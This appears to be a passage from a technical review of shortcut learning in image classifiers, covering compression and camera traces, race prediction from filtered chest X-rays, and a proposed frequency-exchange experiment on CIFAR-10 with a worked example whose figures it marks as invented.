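So the detector used compression as evidence that a picture was real. It must have used other cues as well, since it was right about four-fifths of the uncompressed photographs. Size was probably one of them. Each generator produces pictures of fixed dimensions, while ImageNet photographs vary, and shrinking them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves different traces depending on the original size. Even after the researchers equalised compression, detectors made more mistakes on real photographs close in size to the fakes they were trained on. The uncompressed faces measured 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the same as Midjourney's pictures, which may explain some of the errors in the first row.

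Detectors became more accurate on average after retraining without these differences. When every training image was compressed at JPEG quality 96, average accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.91%, little better than guessing, to 67.17%. Grommelt and colleagues then equalised image size as well, and matched the number of real and generated images in each ImageNet class. Average accuracy across all the generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for a transformer, although the new training sets had less than a quarter as many images. The one notable loss was on Wukong, where detectors trained on Stable Diffusion became about 7 points worse. Wukong's images are the same size as Stable Diffusion's, so the old size cue had helped there.

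This is the best evidence that removing an accidental trace changes what a network learns. It also supports the claim that such traces cause harm, since the original detectors failed on compressed fakes, which are common because social media sites routinely compress uploads. The final comparison changes several things at once, including the cropping method, so we can't tell from it how much each change contributed to the gain.

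Later work has adopted similar controls. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) evaluates detectors on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated GenImage images with similar compression, and on a dataset that stores both kinds in raw format. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs. Its method performed well on both, but some leading detectors were less consistent.

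This case doesn't establish the strict hypothesis, for two reasons. First, compression and resizing mainly affect fine detail, but Grommelt and colleagues didn't filter the images to find which frequencies the detectors used. Second, the label in this task is an image's origin, so almost any difference in handling correlates perfectly with it. In an object dataset, images of cats and trucks usually come from the same websites and go through the same processing, so the correlation a network could learn is much weaker.

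### What pretrained encoders keep about the camera

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 general-purpose encoders for such traces without retraining them. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use for classification or search. Some of the encoders were trained on ImageNet labels, some on images alone, and some, such as CLIP, on images paired with text.

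The researchers processed ImageNet pictures in slightly different ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from an encoder's embedding of each picture. They used six JPEG settings, three levels of sharpening, three of resizing and four interpolation methods for filling in pixels during resizing. Image–text encoders could exceed 80% accuracy on the JPEG, sharpening and resizing tests. Encoders trained on images alone generally did worst. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

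Cameras are harder to study because people use different ones for different subjects. A classifier might identify a sports photographer's camera from the football pitch. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera records. They put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training or the test data, and hid the central 95% of every image. From the remaining border, every image–text encoder identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that subject matter and camera are correlated.

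To see whether the traces affect recognition, the researchers classified each test image by a vote among the most similar training images. They varied how the processing matched the classes:

- If images of the correct class shared the test image's processing and all the others had different processing, or the reverse, accuracy changed considerably for some encoders. JPEG settings had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.
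- If all the training images had one kind of processing and the test image another, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline.
- If processing varied at random across the training images, accuracy was again only slightly below the baseline.

The last two results show that an encoder can contain a readable record of JPEG quality and still classify almost as well when that quality changes, as long as the quality isn't tied to the class. The large effects required artificial set-ups with a separate training set for each test image. Ramos and colleagues call these set-ups extreme but think similar cases could arise in practice.

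They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture of a pair, an encoder had to find the other among distractors. All the encoders did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the query, and at least one fell from near-perfect retrieval to below 85%. In some cases, camera type affected retrieval more than the content of the picture did, even without any artificial processing.

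This effect isn't necessarily high-frequency, because old and new cameras differ in colour and contrast, which are coarse, as well as in noise and sharpening. The JPEG and interpolation traces are more likely to be fine detail, but interpolation had almost no effect on recognition. Search and voting also compare whole embeddings, whereas a classifier with a trained final layer could give the camera information no weight.

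Ramos and colleagues trained image–text encoders with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. These changes greatly reduced the readable processing traces and their influence on recognition, but reduced the camera traces less consistently. Encoders apparently keep such traces when training does nothing to remove them. This can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another image–text encoder, kept less JPEG information than other encoders trained without heavy random changes.

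### Recorded race in filtered X-rays

One high-pass result comes from medicine. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task radiologists generally believe is impossible. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen patient from the group in question higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks reached about 0.97 to 0.99, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on X-rays from other hospitals.

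Gichoya and colleagues then trained and tested networks on filtered images. Performance stayed high after a high-pass filter removed a circle from the centre of the spectrum, even though the filtered images no longer looked like X-rays to the radiologists on the team. The exact cutoff is uncertain because the preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) gives 100 as the circle's diameter in the methods but as its radius in a figure caption. The filter therefore removed everything up to either 50 or 100 cycles. Both cutoffs are well into the fine detail of a 224-by-224 image, the size the network normally received.

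The preprint also gives results for single bands of frequencies. These are AUCs for identifying White patients, and the unfiltered network scored 0.94.

| Band, in the preprint's units | Only this band kept | Only this band removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25–50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75–100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Models can predict recorded race fairly well from almost any frequency band, and no single band is necessary. Low-pass filtering seriously reduced performance only at a diameter of about 10, and X-rays shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels still gave AUCs near 0.79. The high-pass result is good evidence that fine detail contains information about recorded race, but that information isn't confined to high frequencies. Ramesh and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy for object classes in ImageNet.

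What the networks detect is still unclear. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size gave at most 0.65. Darkening the brightest areas, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC near 0.95. Prediction also worked when all the images came from one hospital location or one type of equipment, which is evidence against a machine-specific trace. This result doesn't exclude differences in how staff positioned patients or set the exposure on the same machine.

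Other studies give more weight to such differences. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the way an X-ray was taken affects a model's prediction of race, and that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias. In this literature, it comes closest to showing that a diagnostic model improves when an accidental link is removed. *RadDiff* (2026) fine-tuned a small transformer on 15,000 chest X-rays and also attributed most of the ability to predict race to non-biological confounders.

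Acquisition differences can also be coarse and visible. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), one cue that raised a model's score for Black patients was a lower collarbone relative to the top of the lungs, which can depend on the patient's posture and the angle of the beam.

Race is harder to predict from some kinds of scan than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. The study concludes that the networks were predicting race indirectly, through known confounders.

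### Whether diagnostic models use it

A network trained to predict race shows only that the information is present, because it was rewarded for finding it. The preprint also reports a test closer to a diagnostic model, in which a network was trained to detect disease and then only its last layer was retrained to predict race, with the other layers frozen. The AUCs were 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. The preprint takes this as a sign that diagnostic models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

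Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why a network doesn't necessarily use race to detect disease just because race can be read from its features. Suppose a network computes two numbers for every image, whose sum indicates disease and whose difference indicates race. A new final layer could read race perfectly from the two numbers, but the original layer only adds them, so it would ignore race. Failing to recover race with a new layer can rule out that the network uses it, but recovering race doesn't show whether the network does.

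Later results from Kim, Kim and colleagues support the same point. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), they predicted patient characteristics from the embeddings of six pretrained encoders, four of which had been trained only on natural images. Even the worst encoder distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.71. Training on natural images alone can evidently produce features that reveal race, so finding such features in a diagnostic model is weak evidence that its diagnoses depend on race.

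Their main experiment tested use more directly, on 230,697 X-rays. For each characteristic a, such as race, they estimated the part of the embeddings X that a linear formula could predict from a, subtracted it, and trained a new linear classifier to detect disease and other findings:

$$\tilde X=X-\hat X(a),\qquad \text{dependence}=\mathrm{AUC}(X)-\mathrm{AUC}(\tilde X)$$

| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the embedding | Loss in detecting findings after removal |
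|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing race made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to read, but removing it had about twelve times the effect, which makes sense because heart failure causes several of the findings. The strength of a characteristic's association with the findings among the patients explained about half of the variation in dependence.

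An important limit of this near-null result is that the subtraction removed only what a linear formula could capture. A small neural network could still predict race from the adjusted embeddings with an AUC of 0.91. Non-linear removal gave the same ranking for the five characteristics tested, with a small remaining effect for race and sex. The experiment also used frozen encoders and a linear classifier, and a network trained end to end for diagnosis might behave differently.

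Some researchers believe that diagnostic models do use this information. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* finds that demographic information can be read from models for X-rays, eye scans and skin images, and argues that it leads to unequal performance. An MIT news article republished by Everyday AI reports that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest performance gaps between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* turns this comparison into a formal test that checks whether performance gaps grow as a characteristic becomes easier to read from the model.

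A correlation across models is better evidence that they use race than being able to read race from one model's embedding, but performance gaps between racial groups can have other causes. In one of Glocker and colleagues' datasets, a model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients' scans that showed a finding as "no finding", compared with 20% for White patients. When the researchers resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease rates, both figures were 20%. Some gaps remained for another label, fluid around the lungs. Kim and colleagues found that the encoder tied for the highest dependence on race had the smallest performance gap between racial groups, and the encoder with the lowest dependence had one of the largest.

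Neither Kim's group nor Glocker's split the X-rays by frequency. If a diagnostic model uses information about race, it could get that information just as easily from collarbones and body outlines as from the fine detail left after Gichoya and colleagues' high-pass filter.

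## An experiment that could answer the question for clean data

Removing fine detail from an image also makes it unfamiliar, which weakens most filtering experiments. In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) applied a low-pass filter of radius 10 to ImageNet test images. An ordinary network labelled 4.6% of the filtered images correctly, while a network trained on images filtered the same way labelled 52.0% correctly. A better experiment would leave fine detail in every image and change only whether that detail predicts the label.

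One way to test whether networks learn high-frequency shortcuts from clean data is to exchange fine detail between images. The experiment proposed below combines published methods, but nobody seems to have run all of it. It uses CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 because many of the earlier results come from them, but the same steps apply to larger images and other networks.

### Splitting the images

The experimenter splits each training image x into a low-frequency part L(x) and a high-frequency part H(x) = x − L(x). The filter that produces L(x) multiplies each wave's amplitude by a number that depends on its frequency f and the cutoff r:

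$$m_r(f)=\begin{cases}1 & f\le 0.8r\\ \tfrac12\Big[1+\cos\Big(\pi\,\dfrac{f-0.8r}{0.4r}\Big)\Big] & 0.8r<f<1.2r\\ 0 & f\ge 1.2r\end{cases}$$

Cutoffs of 4, 6, 8 and 12 cycles would cover the range that CIFAR-10 networks seem to depend on most. The experimenter should choose the cutoffs before seeing any results and report the results for every cutoff.

The gradual fade reduces ringing, the ripples that a hard cutoff leaves beside edges. In an ordinary image, the ripples in the two parts cancel when the parts are added back together. After an exchange they no longer cancel, so faint, fine ripples would remain beside a coarse outline and repeat its shape. A Gaussian blur produces no ripples, but it separates the parts less cleanly. If it halves the amplitude at the cutoff, 16% of the amplitude at half that frequency stays in the fine part, and photographs have large amplitudes at those lower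 frequencies.

The program should extend each image by mirroring it before filtering, to avoid artificial jumps at the borders. It should move all three colour channels together, to keep lens fringes intact. It should also keep the new pixel values as decimals, because adding one image's fine part to another's coarse part can produce values below black or above white. An ordinary image file would clip these values, which creates new high frequencies. If the experimenter has to save ordinary image files, lowering the contrast of every image equally, including the unexchanged ones, avoids most of the clipping.

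### Three training sets

The main comparison uses three versions of the training data. The label always comes from the image that supplied the coarse part.

- In the original set, every image keeps its own fine part.
- In the within-class set, each image receives the fine part of another image of its class. A cat's outline might carry another cat's fur, so the fine part still predicts the label.
- In the across-class set, the fine part comes from an image of any class, chosen at random. Overall, the training set contains the same fine detail as before, but that detail no longer predicts the label.

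For the across-class set, the program has to choose at random from all ten classes, including the image's own. If it always picked a different class, a network that recognised the fine part could rule out one of the ten labels. With only two classes, the network could work out the right label every time.

Giving each image a new partner in every epoch would stop the network from memorising particular pairs. But a CIFAR-10 image has about 5,000 possible partners in its own class and 50,000 in the whole training set, and more variety can itself improve training. To match the variety in the two sets, each image in the across-class set should have a fixed pool of 5,000 partners, 500 from each class.

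The experimenter trains networks on each set and tests them on untouched images. Both exchanges produce mismatched images, with the fine edges of one object over the coarse shape of another. The difference in test accuracy between the original and within-class networks measures the combined effect of that mismatch and of losing any information that depends on the two parts lining up. The difference between the within-class and across-class networks measures what the fine part contributes on its own.

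*Noise or Signal* (2020) used the same logic for backgrounds. It pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes, and measured reliance on the background as the difference in accuracy between the two. The same-class images controlled for the marks left by cutting and pasting. The reported differences range from 6 to 22 points.

The control is less complete for frequencies, because images of the same class also fit together better. For example, combining one aeroplane's coarse shape with another's fine part puts smooth sky in roughly the right place, which a truck's fine part would not do. To check for this, one can build a second across-class set by exchanging fine parts only between images with similar amounts of fine detail. The amount of detail then still predicts the label, but its pattern mostly does not. If the gap shrinks a lot, the networks were using little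 more than the amount of detail.

Testing the presence claim requires one more network. The experimenter gives each across-class image the label of its fine part, much as Lin and colleagues did, trains the network on these images, and tests it on new images built the same way. Accuracy above 10% would show that the fine part predicts the class.

### How far published exchanges go

Mukai, Kumano and Yamasaki (2022), in *Improving Robustness of CNNs to Out-of-Distribution Data by Data Augmentation*, exchanged the high-frequency parts of CIFAR-10 images within each class, using a hard circular cutoff. When they added the new images to the ordinary ones, a ResNet-18's test accuracy rose from 93.50% to 94.07%. *Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2023) used wavelets, which also separate coarse from fine content, and shuffled the fine components within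 each subclass. Neither method includes an exchange across classes, which would show how much the label information matters.

Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023) came closest to the full comparison in *HybridAugment++*. To make networks more robust, they exchanged fine parts between images of any class, and they compared this method with their own version of the within-class method. The table gives average results for five convolutional networks. Corruption error is the error rate on damaged images relative to an older network's, so lower is better.

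| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-10 corruption error | CIFAR-100 corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 94.2% | 72.9% | 28.3 | 54.7 |
| With within-class exchange | 93.0% | 71.9% | 20.3 | 48.9 |
| With across-class exchange | 92.9% | 71.1% | 18.3 | 44.0 |

On CIFAR-100, all five networks were 0.2 to 1.2 points more accurate on ordinary images with the within-class exchange. On CIFAR-10, they ranged from 0.2 points less accurate to 0.8 points more accurate, which is too inconsistent to mean much. These results are some evidence that networks gain a little accuracy from class information in fine detail, at least when there are many classes to tell apart.

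The experiment by Yucel and colleagues probably understates the effect. They kept the original images in every training batch, so the networks could still learn that fine detail predicts the label. Their blur was also very light. A direct calculation from its settings shows that it keeps 57% of the amplitude of the highest-frequency wave that fits along a row of pixels, so the exchange replaced less than half of even that wave. The proposed experiment would leave out the original images and use a much stronger split.

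The corruption results show why the within-class control matters. Within-class exchange, which leaves the fine detail predictive, lowered the CIFAR-10 error by 8 points, and across-class exchange lowered it by 10. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than less reliance on fine detail, such as training on more varied images. Without the control, the full 10-point drop might have suggested that reliance on fine detail had made the ordinary networks fragile.

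Other augmentation methods also mix frequencies, but a gain from any of them doesn't show whether the original network had relied on fine detail that predicted the label. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) recombines the amplitudes and phases of images, which changes coarse and fine content together. *FreqDebias* (2025) mixes the dominant amplitudes of different forged images, a kind of within-class exchange, to stop deepfake detectors from depending on a few frequencies. *D-GAP* (2025) augments images in both frequency and pixel space to improve results on new domains.

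### Images whose two parts disagree

Accuracy on untouched images is not a sensitive measure of use. If the coarse part is enough to classify 93% of images, even a perfect fine pattern can add only 7 points, however strongly the network responds to it. The use claim therefore needs test images whose two parts come from different classes:

$$h_{ij}=L(x_i)+H(x_j)$$

The experimenter gives these hybrids to the network trained on the original set, because the question is what ordinary training produces. Within-class training might teach a network to rely more on fine detail than usual, because the two parts would then provide separate evidence about the label.

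Suppose x_i shows a cat. The experimenter should compare how often the network outputs "truck" when the fine part comes from a truck with how often it does so when the fine part comes from some other class. Both kinds of image are equally odd, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain a difference. The experimenter should also report how often the output matches neither part, since a ratio of fine to coarse matches would not show this.

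Researchers have run hybrid tests many times, with conflicting results. *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans* (2022) used 63,000 hybrids of ten kinds of fruit and found that networks' answers broadly matched what people see. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, however, the responses of a network trained on ordinary images changed when the fine part of a hybrid changed, but stayed similar when the coarse part changed.

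The choice of cutoff can produce either result. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested models that answer questions about images. They built 1,680 hybrids from 16 classes, with every class appearing equally often as the coarse and the fine part. The table shows how often four models chose the coarse part's class, counting only answers that matched one of the two parts. The cutoffs are converted here to cycles along each side of the 448-pixel image.

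| Cutoff | Coarse part's class chosen |
|---|---|
| 11 cycles | at most 1.3% |
| 34 cycles | 42.1% to 60.4% |
| 67 cycles | 92.7% to 96.4% |
| 112 cycles or more | at least 99.9% |

Depending on the cutoff, the same models would count as almost completely biased towards either fine detail or coarse shape. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that such a bias is meaningful only relative to the cutoff. People chose the coarse part in 79.5% of cases when the cutoff was 34 cycles, but they saw the images on phones, where fine detail is harder to see.

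How a model divides up an image also affects the result. One of the four models, Gemma-4-E4B, lets the user limit how many tokens represent an image. With the same weights, its answer matched the coarse part in 42.1% of hybrids at about 1,100 tokens and in 80.5% at 70 tokens. Comparisons between networks should therefore keep the input size and, for transformers, the area covered by each token as similar as possible.

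Li and colleagues vary the cutoff to find the "reversal frequency", at which the network is equally likely to choose either part. On grey CIFAR-10 images it was about 8.4 cycles for their ordinary network and 5.9 for the one modelled on the mouse visual cortex. This measure works well for comparing networks on the same images, but it doesn't show that either network prefers one part, because moving the cutoff also changes how much information about the class each part contains.

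At a cutoff of 4 cycles, a hybrid's fine part includes the truck's sharp outline, so a network that answers "truck" may be recognising the same shape a person would. The hybrids with a cutoff of 12 cycles are a better test for patterns that people overlook. Showing people only the fine parts and asking them to label each one would show at which cutoffs they can no longer recognise the object.

### Matching the parts to test preference

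The hybrid test measures preference only when the coarse and fine parts predict the label equally well. To find a cutoff where they do, the experimenter trains separate networks on coarse parts alone and on fine parts alone, then tests each on the kind of images it was trained on.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues' results show that such a cutoff exists for ImageNet. With a split at 25 cycles, a small convolutional network reached 66.5% accuracy on the coarse parts and 70.6% on the fine parts. At 45 cycles, the figures were 70.6% and 68.1%. Linear interpolation suggests the two accuracies would be equal near 37 cycles. Gavrikov and colleagues' models showed almost no preference between the two parts at a similar cutoff, 34 cycles, as we would expect if they relied on whichever part was more informative. The two studies used different networks, classes and filters, so this is only suggestive.

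Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that high-frequency features dominate when the two parts conflict. Their evidence comes from similar classes, such as species of spider. When they gave the network only low frequencies, it assigned several species to one class, and its answers became correct as they added finer detail. But fine detail distinguishes those species, so the network was following the better predictor. They didn't test hybrids whose two parts were equally predictive.

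The two parts should also be informative about the same images. To ensure this, the experimenter can divide the training images into five groups, train the coarse-only and fine-only networks on four of them, and keep the images in the fifth that both networks classify correctly. Repeating this with each group held out in turn gives a set of images that can be classified from either part alone. These images will be easier than average, so the result may not apply to the whole dataset.

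The next step varies the strength of the fine part:

$$x_g=L(x)+g\,H(x)$$

The experimenter trains a new network at each of five values of g (¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4), tests each network on hybrids with the same g, and reports the value of g at which the network follows each part in half of the hybrids. Training a separate network at each strength matters because an ordinary network would not have been trained on images with an exaggerated fine part.

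For CIFAR-10 images split at 8 cycles, an exact 1/f² law would give the fine part about 57% of the coarse part's contrast. The two parts would have equal contrast at a g of about 1.8, so contrast alone could explain a balance near that value. A balance at 0.5, where the fine part has less than a third of the coarse part's contrast, would be good evidence of a preference for fine detail if it held across several network designs.

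Li and colleagues' ordinary network was balanced near 8 cycles at natural contrast (g = 1). This looks like mild evidence of such a preference, but they didn't check whether the two parts were equally predictive at that cutoff.

### Planted patterns and random labels

A null result means little unless the experimenter knows how small an effect the test could have detected. The experimenter can find this out by planting patterns of known strength. The across-class set is the best place to plant them because its own fine detail no longer predicts the label, so any class information in the fine part must come from the planted pattern.

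The pattern should resemble something that could occur by accident. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a shortcut "perfect" if it appears in every image of one class and nowhere else, "semi-perfect" if it appears only in that class but not in every image, and "soft" if the link is looser. The patterns in the usual unlearnable examples are close to perfect, while most accidental traces are probably soft. A reasonable choice is a regular relation between neighbouring pixels, like those left by resizing, that matches the image's class 60% of the time and a random class otherwise. This relation also survives the random cropping used in training, whereas a pattern fixed to particular pixels may not.

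The experimenter plants the pattern in both the training and the test images, at strengths of ¼, ½, 1 and 2 brightness steps out of 255. The test's detection limit is the weakest strength that measurably raises accuracy compared with the same set without the pattern. Moving the same patterns onto images of other classes would also calibrate the hybrid test.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) already uses part of this method. It adds faint noise patterns across medical images and links them to the diagnosis in the training data, but balances them across diagnoses in the validation and test data. This measures the harm done by a known shortcut. Varying the pattern's strength would turn it into a calibration.

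A run with random labels checks for errors in the procedure. The experimenter assigns labels at random to the training and test images, then carries out every step as before, treating the random groups as classes. All the networks should score about 10% on new images. A higher score would mean the processing had made the groups distinguishable, for instance because a program had adjusted the contrast of each group separately.

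### Object detail or camera trace

Even a clear effect would leave open whether the network relies on fur or on sensor noise. If the dataset records which camera took each picture, two more exchanges can separate these:

| Source of the fine part | Object detail predicts the label | Camera trace predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, any camera in its natural proportion | yes | yes |
| Same class, all cameras equally often | yes | no |
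| Any class, same camera | no | yes |
| Any class, any camera | no | no |

This requires every camera to have photographed every class. The same method works for JPEG quality or original image size, which can also leave traces. CIFAR-10 doesn't record any of these properties, so this part needs a different dataset, such as photographs that still have their camera metadata. The experimenter should shrink all the images in the same way and avoid compressing them again after the exchange.

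Testing the harm claim requires new photographs of the same classes, taken with cameras that weren't used for the training set. Each camera should photograph every class equally often, so that its trace doesn't predict the label. Ideally, one of the training-set cameras would also photograph the same objects, to separate the effect of the camera from that of the objects.

All the networks will probably do worse on the new pictures, so the informative comparison is between the networks trained on the two same-class sets in the table. Both can learn fine object detail, but only one can learn to associate a camera with a class. If that network loses more accuracy on the new cameras, the association caused the extra loss. A comparison with the across-class network alone would be less clear, since a new camera might also blur useful detail such as fur.

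### Augmentation, pretraining and chance

Ordinary data augmentation can hide or imitate the effect. Training with blur, added noise or JPEG compression makes a network less dependent on fine detail, and small rotations blur that detail. The main runs should therefore use only random crops and flips, applied after the exchange so that the two parts move together. The harm test needs particular care because augmentation can resemble the change being tested. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) dealt with this by training a second model without the augmentations that overlapped its test conditions and basing its conclusions about robustness on that model.

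Networks should also start from random weights. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs has already learned to respond to some fine patterns, and training on exchanged images might not remove those responses. Pretrained networks are common, so they are worth testing in a separate run, but that result would combine the effects of both datasets.

Chance differences between training runs are about as large as the effects in question. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained many networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings, and their accuracy averaged 94.42%. Some pairs differed by more than a percentage point only because of their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the images. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), which tried 500 seeds, results around 90.5% were as common as results around 91.0%. The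 2023 paper attributes the variation almost entirely to the limited size of the test set, and finds that a seed with high test accuracy is hardly any better on new images.

Five seeds for each training set and cutoff would be a reasonable minimum. With four cutoffs, the main comparison then needs 45 networks: 5 for the original set and 20 each for the within-class and across-class sets.

### A worked example with invented numbers

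Suppose the experiment used 10,000 untouched test images and 10,000 photographs from new cameras, with these results at a cutoff of 8 cycles. **All the figures are invented.**

| Training set | Untouched test images | New cameras | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0% | 84.5% | 8.5 points |
| Within-class | 88.0% | 80.0% | 8.0 points |
| Within-class, cameras balanced | 87.5% | 81.5% | 6.0 points |
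| Across-class | 86.5% | 80.5% | 6.0 points |

The within-class network beats the across-class one by 1.5 points on untouched images. If the two networks had been tested on different images, the standard error of this difference, a measure of how far it would typically vary by chance, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times0.12}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.865\times0.135}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0047$$

or 0.47 points. But both networks see the same images, and most images are easy or hard for both. Only those on which one network is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Let b be the number that only the within-class network gets right and c the number that only the across-class network gets right, with n images in total. The standard error is then

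$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With b = 520 and c = 370, the standard error is about 0.30 points, so the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0.9 to 2.1 points.

That interval describes one pair of networks. Suppose five pairs with different seeds gave differences of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 points. Their average is again 1.5, with a standard error of 0.14 across seeds. This smaller figure treats the test images as fixed, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about new images. Researchers usually account for both seeds and images by resampling them together many times and measuring how much the average varies.

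An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.84 points for one pair of networks. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points, about the size of Yucel and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10, would take either about 175,000 test images with one pair or an average over many pairs. If planted patterns of ½, 1 and 2 brightness steps raised accuracy by 0.3, 1.2 and 4.1 points, the smallest detectable pattern would be between half a step and one step.

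The hybrid test gives a much clearer signal, since an effect barely visible in ordinary accuracy can be obvious when a hybrid's two parts disagree. Suppose the ordinary network predicts a given class for 21% of 10,000 hybrids when the fine part comes from that class, and for 5% when it comes from another. The difference is 16 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, conflict tests don't measure how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue, so both measurements are needed.

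On the new cameras, the within-class network loses 2 points more than the version with balanced cameras. If the gap between them has a standard error of 0.30 points on each test set, the change in that gap has a standard error of about 0.42, so the extra loss is well beyond chance. The balanced version keeps most of the benefit of fine detail on the old images, and it loses no more on the new cameras than the across-class network does. In this invented case, fine object detail helped and carried over to new cameras, while the camera traces caused the extra loss.

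### What each outcome would mean

The table shows how the main outcomes would bear on the four claims. "Against" means evidence against an effect larger than the detection limit at the cutoffs tested.

| Outcome | Presence | Use | Preference | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network trained on the fine parts' labels scores about 10% on new images | against | against | not testable | against |
| That network scores well above 10%, but the ordinary network's answers don't move towards the fine part's class | for | against | open | against |
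| The ordinary network's answers move towards the fine part's class | for | for | open | open |
| With equally predictive parts, networks follow the fine part even when it has much less contrast | for | for | for | open |
| With equally predictive parts, networks follow whichever has more contrast | for | for | against | open |
| With equally predictive parts, networks follow the coarse part even when it has less contrast | for | open | against | open |
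| On new cameras, networks that could learn camera traces lose more accuracy than those that couldn't | for | for | open | for |
| On new cameras, both lose the same amount | open | open | open | against, for camera traces |

The preference result could depend on the cutoff, since a network might favour fine detail at 8 cycles but not at 12. The results for use and harm also depend on the dataset. If every camera photographed every class equally often, the dataset contains no camera shortcut to learn, so finding no harm there would be little evidence about harm in less carefully assembled datasets.
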